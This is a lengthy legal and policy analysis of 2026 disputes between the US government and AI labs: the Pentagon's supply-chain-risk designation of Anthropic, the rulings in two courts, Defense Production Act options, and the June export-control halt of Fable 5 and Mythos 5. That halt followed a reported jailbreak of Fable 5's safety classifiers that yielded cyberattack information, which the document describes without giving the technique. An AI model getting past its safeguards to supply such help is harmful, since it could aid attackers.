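Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review. The Pentagon had agreed to contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring every AI contract in the department to include standard "any lawful use" wording within 180 days. Under that wording, only the law, and not the supplier's own policies, limits how the armed forces may use a model.

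Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday. By then, other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Rozenshtein wrote the day after the meeting that Hegseth did not need a case he could win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

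Anthropic refused, and on the Friday Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they meant to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes.

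### The reasons on each side

The Pentagon objected partly to a supplier setting its own limits on the military. After the September ruling, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the fact that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On this view, Congress and the courts set those limits.

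The Pentagon also had a practical worry about relying on Claude. Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model that stopped it from doing some things government users asked for, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the court's account of the alarm that followed at the Pentagon and at the contractor that supplied the software, and of the doubt about whether Anthropic might "cause their software to stop working" and put troops in danger. Commanders can plan around a tool's known limits more easily than around the risk that its maker will decide during an operation that the contract forbids its use.

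Anthropic answered that it had enforced, openly and in good faith, terms that the Pentagon had signed. It had kept the same two restrictions since it first sold to the military. It disputed that an immediate designation was the only option reasonably available, and it said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI policy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the government complained of, and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of its model, once it was deployed.

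Dropping the claim weakens the Pentagon's most alarming scenario. If Anthropic cannot access the deployed model, it cannot switch off Claude in the middle of a battle. The remaining danger is that an updated version might refuse more than the current one does. The Pentagon could test each update before installing it, but no set of tests covers every situation a war might produce. Some of the concern therefore remains, though the principle about who decides does not depend on that concern.

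Rozenshtein blames Congress more than he blames Anthropic or the Pentagon. He argues that if Congress had passed rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military and the ultimatum would never have come. That seems right about Anthropic's side. Such rules would also have given the Pentagon limits set by legislators, which it would have to accept by its own argument.

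### Where the courts stand

In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The statute behind the designation defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will commit sabotage or subversion, and she held that a company enforcing its contract does not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. She granted a permanent injunction, and nothing further had happened in that case by mid-October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

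The appeals court in Washington considered the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines the risk more loosely. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress meant malicious conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held instead that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive, and that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it.

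On the facts, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. This means that Hegseth had enough evidence to justify his concern, not that the court found Claude would have failed in combat. The court rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons and had let the company contest them.

The difference between the statutes explains much of the conflict between the rulings, but the judges also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for what it said. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, regardless of what the company said in public.

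Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her objection is serious because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, all these labs manipulate their products, and the Pentagon can choose which to treat as a risk.

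The designation under the 2018 law continues to bind defence contractors unless Anthropic's challenge to the Washington ruling succeeds. The California court's decision about the other designation does not change this.

### Three demands the government could make

If Hegseth had issued an order under the Defense Production Act, its legality would have depended on what it required. Rozenshtein first asks whether the Act can force a company to make something new or only redirect what it already makes. The Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency, FEMA, read the Act as covering new products. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted the president to have that power, and it did not. The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before the executive claims vast powers, supports Baker's argument. The court had recently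 used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

#### Claude without the contractual limits

The government would argue that an unrestricted Claude is the same product on different terms, since the weights do not change. It could issue a priority order and have the Commerce Department override Anthropic's right to insist on its regular terms, or it could use the allocation power, which expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would argue that it sells a service, that the restrictions are part of that service, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein agrees, but suspects the breadth of the allocation wording favours the government.

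The September ruling makes this demand look less useful than it did in February. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". If that is true, removing a clause from the contract would leave some of the refusals in the model's weights, and the Pentagon would have to ask for a retrained model to get the Claude it wanted.

#### A retrained model

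Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government could still argue from the text that retraining is a service, because the Act defines services to include developing a critical technology item. The closest precedent dates from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, ruling that the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. The Pentagon would start from a stronger position, since the Defense Production Act explicitly grants a power to compel.

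Anthropic could also invoke the First Amendment. If decisions about training resemble an editor's decisions about what to print, an order to remove Claude's refusals would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes, and it is unclear how it applies to a language model. The order could also be hard to carry out, because it would bind the company but would not stop the researchers who know how to retrain Claude from resigning.

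Bullock expected that if Anthropic received either kind of order, it would comply under protest to avoid criminal penalties and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days.

#### An order to stop

Rozenshtein considers only demands to supply, but the wording he analyses fits a halt order even less well. A priority order makes a company do one job before another, and a halt order gives it no job to do. The government can also require a company to accept a contract, but the contract must be for a good or service. A government lawyer could perhaps draft one in which the "service" is to refrain from training, but a court that doubts whether the Act covers new products would be unlikely to accept it.

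Allocation comes closest, because rationing does withhold goods from some users. During the Korean War, a civilian manufacturer might have got less copper than it wanted because the government needed copper for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government must find that a material is essential to defence and that it cannot get enough of it in the ordinary way. Those findings do not fit a model that officials think is too dangerous to exist, because the government's concern is not a shortage of it.

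The government's best argument for using the Act to halt a lab would be that a halt serves the Act's purpose. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and a model that could disable power grids threatens both. Preventing an attack is therefore the sort of aim the Act serves, but this does not add a power to prohibit, and Title I still provides only ways to obtain and distribute things. Title VII would be more helpful, because the president could demand reports on training runs, which would help enforce a halt ordered under another law. In June, when the government wanted to stop two models, it used export controls.

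### Diverting the computers

A government that could not order a lab to stop training might still take away the computers it trains on. The allocation power covers facilities as well as materials and services, so the government could reserve part of a data centre's capacity for defence work. It could send the order to the lab or to the cloud company that owns the chips. If the order went to the cloud company, Section 707 would protect that company from the lab's claim for damages. The scarcity argument is also much stronger here, because demand for advanced chips exceeds supply.

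Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a training run needs 90 days on a full cluster, and that the government diverts 60 percent of the cluster on the first day. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the run now takes

90 / (1 − 0.6) = 225 days

which is a delay of 135 days. The delay grows faster than the share diverted. Taking 20 percent adds only 22.5 days, while taking 90 percent stretches the run to 900 days, which in a fast-moving industry amounts to cancelling it. Timing matters too. If the government diverts the same 60 percent halfway through, the second half takes 112.5 days and the whole run takes 157.5.

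Real training runs do not scale this neatly, and a lab would adapt to the order. Suppose the lab in the example owns a second cluster of the same size for serving customers, and the government takes 60 percent of everything. The lab then has the equivalent of 80 percent of one cluster left. If it stops serving customers and uses all of that for training, the run takes 112.5 days instead of 225. The order would have delayed training by about three weeks and shut down the lab's customer business in the meantime. To prevent this, officials would have to dictate how the lab uses its remaining chips. They would then be regulating training directly, which brings back the problem with halt orders.

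The government also needs a use for the diverted chips. If the Pentagon really needs them, the slower training run is a side effect that ends when the need does. If the Pentagon doesn't need them and they sit idle, the lab can argue in court that the allocation is really a halt order. And if the government uses them to train a powerful model of its own, the danger of losing control moves from the lab to the government. Diversion could gain a few months in an emergency that happened to coincide with heavy military demand for computing, but using it to stop a lab because its work is dangerous would require a pretext.

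### Indispensable and a risk

Rozenshtein remarked in February that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile. An order under the Defense Production Act would imply that the country's defence needs Anthropic's technology so badly that the government must compel access to it, while a supply-chain-risk designation would imply that the same technology is too risky to use. This criticism became stronger in early June, when the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos during the 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products.

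The best reply is that the company was a risk because it was indispensable. A hospital that buys a vital drug from a single maker has good reason to worry if the maker starts attaching conditions to its use. The hospital can try to bind the maker to supply the drug, or it can find another maker. Threatening the first and then doing the second is consistent, because both are ways to escape the same dependence. The 180 days also fit this reply, since removing a product that hardly mattered would not take six months.

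The reply works for two threats made as alternatives, but not for two orders in force together, because the findings behind the orders conflict. To exclude Anthropic, Hegseth had to say that the Pentagon could do without Claude after a transition. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, the president would have to find that the Pentagon could not meet its needs otherwise in order to compel Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers would cite the first finding to any court considering the second, along with the rival labs that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

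Forcing Anthropic to supply its model would also have done little about the risk that the Washington court accepted, which was that Anthropic trains the model and can shape what it will and won't do. Anthropic would still have trained the model, and would have had less reason than before to make it do what the Pentagon wanted. To end this dependence by force, the Pentagon would need the weights and people able to retrain them. That is much more than Hegseth asked for in February, and it is closer to seizure than to compelled supply.

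Since September, the designation may partly substitute for the Act as a way to make companies supply the Pentagon. Henderson warned that a contractor in a dispute with the Pentagon must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This threat puts much the same pressure on a supplier that depends on defence contracts as a compulsory order would, and the Pentagon can make it without finding that anything is scarce. But it does not get the Pentagon a model from a lab that would rather lose the business, as Anthropic would.

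## Stopping a released model: the export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two newest models off the market for 18 days. This is the main real case of a government halting a frontier model on security grounds. Commerce wanted fewer people to use Claude, while the Pentagon wanted to do more with it than Anthropic would allow. Commerce acted by letter under an export law, so much of the dispute over the order is about whether a company exports a model when a foreigner types a question into it.

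### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials, according to media reports collected in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon's researchers had got the model to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. It is unclear whether Amazon ran these tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion.

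On Friday 12 June officials held several calls with Dario Amodei. The company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it got its last answer just before 9:59 p.m. The government had issued the order about a day after its warning, and the company completed a worldwide shutdown in under five hours.

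Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously told it of any national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts may be partly true, since officials could have set the 90-minute deadline after hours of requests. On either account, the company had only hours to answer a technical claim about its product.

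Getting the models back took much longer. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily from that weekend. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the order stopped

The order covered only two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models, train new ones and prepare to sell shares to the public. Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the two models, but he required a licence before Anthropic gave either one to a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. A German engineer in Ohio with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a German colleague on a work visa could not have done so without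 Anthropic getting a licence.

Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it had no quick way to check users' immigration status and risked criminal penalties if it guessed wrong. A bank card and an American address don't establish that status, and employees of a dozen nationalities may use the same American company's account. This explanation is convincing for Fable 5, which by Anthropic's account had reached hundreds of millions of people. It is a little weaker for Mythos 5, because only a small number of partners had it, and they could perhaps have checked their own staff within days.

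Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order did not cover American employees, so it restricted internal use by nationality but did not prohibit it. Anthropic has said publicly that it shut off access for customers and foreign staff, but not whether its American researchers kept working with the two models. The order also did not address the danger that a lab might lose control of a system during its own research.

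### How the letter worked

Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, the Commerce Department requires licences to export sensitive technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. A company normally learns whether it needs a licence by looking up its product on a public control list. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted product because of who might use it and for what purpose.

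An "is informed" letter is the fastest way for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose an export licence requirement. BIS writes to one company, usually in confidence, to say that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement binds the company immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

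Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service of certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain or use the item. The second provision is a clause of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this clause before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

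The letter almost certainly did not rely on a control-list entry for model weights. The Biden administration had tried to create one in its AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the letter, calls a control-list basis unlikely for this reason. So the government created a requirement for two named products rather than applying an existing rule about AI models to Anthropic.

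The order formally imposed a licence requirement rather than a ban. Anthropic could apply through the bureau's online portal for an "individually validated" licence, which officials grant after examining a particular application. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to send a model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. It also needed one for a deemed export, the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats that release as an export to the person's home country, so showing controlled source code to a Canadian in Seattle counts as sending it to Canada.

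Individual licences suit a company that ships a few hundred machines a year to known buyers, but the government never got them to work for a service that anyone can join in a minute. When the government restored access, it removed the licence requirement, first for some users and then for all.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The letter contained very little of the government's case. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he noted a risk that military-intelligence users in countries of concern would deploy the models. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick stated the risk that the regulation requires him to find but gave no facts to support it.

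David Sacks wrote in a public post that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Sacks's account, the government acted reluctantly against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety.

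Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a bypass. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. As of 12 June, the company had received only verbal evidence from officials.

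In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But the company reported that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic attributed the result to how it had set its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A classifier cannot perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic sets it to block many that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets past the classifier may therefore get help only with requests inside that margin, such as routine defensive security work, and not with a serious attack. Anthropic said this is what happened in Amazon's tests.

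These claims come from the accused company, which ran the comparisons itself, but they have some outside support. The Miami Herald reports that on 14 June over 80 security specialists, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department has not published an assessment confirming or contradicting this.

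The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak had obtained, which was nothing that a weaker model could not provide. The government seems to have asked what someone might obtain by pushing further, since the model beneath Fable 5's safeguards is the same one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer the public without them. An official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. If that is the right comparison, Haiku's ability to reproduce the demonstration does not help Anthropic much. But every safeguard has some narrow weakness, and if that is enough to justify halting a model because of its underlying capabilities, no lab could release a highly capable model to the public. Anthropic made this objection on the first day, when it warned that the same standard would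 halt new releases across the industry.

There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard. The proposal is sensible, although Anthropic's own case looks best on the first criterion.

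#### Reports about China

Two further reports about China fit the order's legal basis better than the jailbreak does. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the method Amazon found, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5. If the government had evidence of either, it had a much stronger case than the one Sacks made in public.

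Others suspected a motive unrelated to the evidence. The order came three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Hegseth's reaction shows that one department was hostile to Anthropic, but a different department issued the order and lifted it within three weeks. A campaign to destroy the company would probably have lasted longer.

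In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's warning, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Outsiders can't easily judge how much analysis CAISI could have done between Thursday's warning and Friday's letter, though it may have drawn on its tests from before the release.

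### Is remote use an export?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling as an export: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law because they are the technology itself, and a foreign employee who works with them directly has probably received a controlled release. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have barred some of Anthropic's researchers while leaving Fable 5 available in every country Anthropic serves.

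A more ambitious argument is that the model's answers might themselves be exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such software, its answer might therefore be an export. This argument avoids any dispute over release, because the company plainly releases each answer to the user. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick required a licence for the models, and that his letter did not mention answers or name any controlled item they might help to build.

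Even if export law covers some of Fable 5's answers, it does not cover help with things like spreadsheets, which is what most people ask for. Rozenshtein thinks the government could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to keep controlled information from getting out. That argument would depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

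On the remaining ground, access, the government has to show that a company releases a model's technology by letting someone use it. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this "a considerable stretch" and relies mainly on BIS's past positions. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access, because neither reveals the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

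The government's best answer is that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs do this to its models. If enough replies can reproduce much of what a model can do, then access to the model gradually leaks the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distilling a model with reconstructing the source code of ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, from which a skilled person can slowly work out much of the original. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one. The distillation argument also fits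 the facts of June poorly. Rivals can distil any model, yet the government left Opus 4.8 online, and nobody in the administration described distillation as the emergency.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not already cover such use. That gives the critics some support but does not settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

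Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software, a defence that the Harvard Law Review essay describes as plausible. This argument works as an alternative to the claim that users never receive the model, although the two seem to conflict. If using Fable 5 discloses its technology, then Anthropic had already disclosed it to a vast public, and if using it discloses nothing, there was no export. The defence would hardly help with Mythos 5, because Anthropic had given that version only to selected partners.

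According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions law would have been a worse basis for the order than export controls, even though the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public, but even he thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The government's position is strong only for employees who handle the weights, and a ban on those employees might also do the most harm to the work of making the model safe.

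### Can one letter do the work of a rule?

Even if access is an export, Lutnick may have needed to do more than write a letter. The text of ECRA published by GovInfo lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on emerging technology, for example "by informing a person that a license is required for export". That gives the government a good textual argument that a letter was enough. But the same sentence limits the power to technology already identified under an earlier subsection, which requires public notice and a comment period. Nobody has pointed to a public process that identified Fable 5, or models like it, before 12 June.

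The military-intelligence provision has no such requirement, so BIS can act at once. The version BIS published lets it inform a company individually that it needs a licence for "specific exports" where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military-intelligence user. But those users belong to a short list of countries, while Lutnick's order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. The interim-control clause has no list of countries, but it seems to presuppose a public process.

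The government could reply that diversion can begin anywhere. A Chinese intelligence officer can use an account registered in Toronto instead of Beijing, and a worldwide requirement may be the only kind that stops him. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an online service. But it is also broad, because it would let BIS extend a rule about a few countries to every country whenever a product is easy to pass on, as most software is.

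On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, raised these points with Lutnick. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, what facts showed a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and what criteria would end the restriction. It requested answers by 26 June. Kessler addressed some of these questions in testimony in July, when he confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not go through the same process as licence applications. He may be correct about licence applications, but the members had asked about the separate process for deciding that something is an emerging technology.

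The best argument for using a letter is speed. If a foreign service were exploiting a jailbreak, a comment period of several months would be useless. A letter can give officials time to investigate, which is roughly the purpose of interim controls. But a letter to one company sets no standard for the others. Rozenshtein calls this one "standardless" and thinks Congress should set up a proper process if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off. Amodei had called for a legal power to block dangerous releases only days before he received the letter, so the company and its critics in government were close to agreement on this point.

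#### Why no court decided

One customer, an American company called Legion that makes software for litigators, sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the order. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and that the company said it had lost overnight the tool at the centre of its development. Legion argued that remote access is not a release and that a model's answers are protected informational materials. The government lifted the order a week after the suit began, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

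No court is known to have ruled on the order, so any view of its legality is a prediction. The government succeeded in taking the models offline, which shows that a lab will obey such a letter but doesn't establish that the letter was lawful. If the government can impose a halt in an afternoon and withdraw it within three weeks, a judge may never decide whether it was lawful, and the government can use the same power again.

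### How the government lifted the order

US officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The government published no more specific conditions. It came closest to listing its reasons in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress", wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

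That letter allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5, and it covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Approved companies therefore no longer had to separate their staff by nationality, which had been the practical problem with the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted for four more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

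On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, which fits the letter of 26 June but not this one. Anthropic also wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to further partners, at home and abroad, so the government still had some say over who got the model.

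Anthropic made one technical change, training a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and significant computing power for joint testing and research. It did not call any of this a condition of lifting the order. Some of the promises extend nearly two years of work with the government, and others follow from the 2 June executive order on voluntary testing, so it is impossible to say how much of the package Anthropic would have offered anyway.

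The timing suggests that the pressure on Anthropic mattered. The company had confidentially filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and an open-ended ban on its best product was very bad news for investors. Amodei stepped back from the negotiations to reduce friction, and Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick in his place. When Legion sued, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. In March, by contrast, it had gone to court within days of the Pentagon excluding it from defence work. Anthropic probably responded differently largely because Fable 5 was a much bigger part of its business than the defence contracts.

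The government was also under pressure. Rozenshtein observed that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Pressure on both sides helps explain why they settled in 18 days without agreeing on whether the jailbreak had been dangerous.

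The halt was technically easy to reverse, since Anthropic only had to turn access back on, but some of the consequences will last longer. Legion claimed that a small company cannot regain lost ground in such a fast-moving field, although it made that claim to win an injunction. Foreign governments now have a reason to pay for AI systems that Washington cannot switch off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs may be less open with the government about their models if openness can lead to an order like this one. The case gives no guidance on a model whose weights are already public.

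### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

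OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. The company had accepted a short delay because it saw this as the surest way to a general release within weeks. CAISI then carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

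Whether OpenAI needed permission is disputed. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This seems legally correct, since the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked Kessler in July whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route. Companies that hear both statements will probably base their decisions on Kessler's.

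The OpenAI case also bears on the government's claim that Mythos was in a class of its own. By OpenAI's figures, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. If the two labs' models were that close, the main difference between the cases was timing. The government reached OpenAI before the launch and could ask for a delay, whereas Fable 5 was already in public use when Amazon's warning arrived. Asking before launch was much less disruptive for the companies, since OpenAI had no customers to cut off. It also made the government's action harder to challenge in court, because OpenAI had agreed to a request and there was no order to contest.

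## Emergency powers and the legal limits on seizing a company

OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6, so nobody learned what the government would have done if the company had refused. An export order can keep a model from foreigners, and the Defense Production Act can change whose orders a lab fills first, but neither lets the government take over a company or clearly lets it forbid training. A president who wanted to do either would turn to the emergency statutes or claim that the office itself grants the power, as President Truman did in 1952.

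### Sanctions law and an American lab

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most American sanctions. It lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions without asking Congress first, which appeals to anyone who wants to stop a company quickly. But the president must meet several conditions, and some are hard to meet when the target is an American lab.

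The president begins by declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which is easy to do. The emergency lasts a year and he can keep renewing it, while Congress can end it only by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case that ended Trump's emergency tariffs, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) are still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

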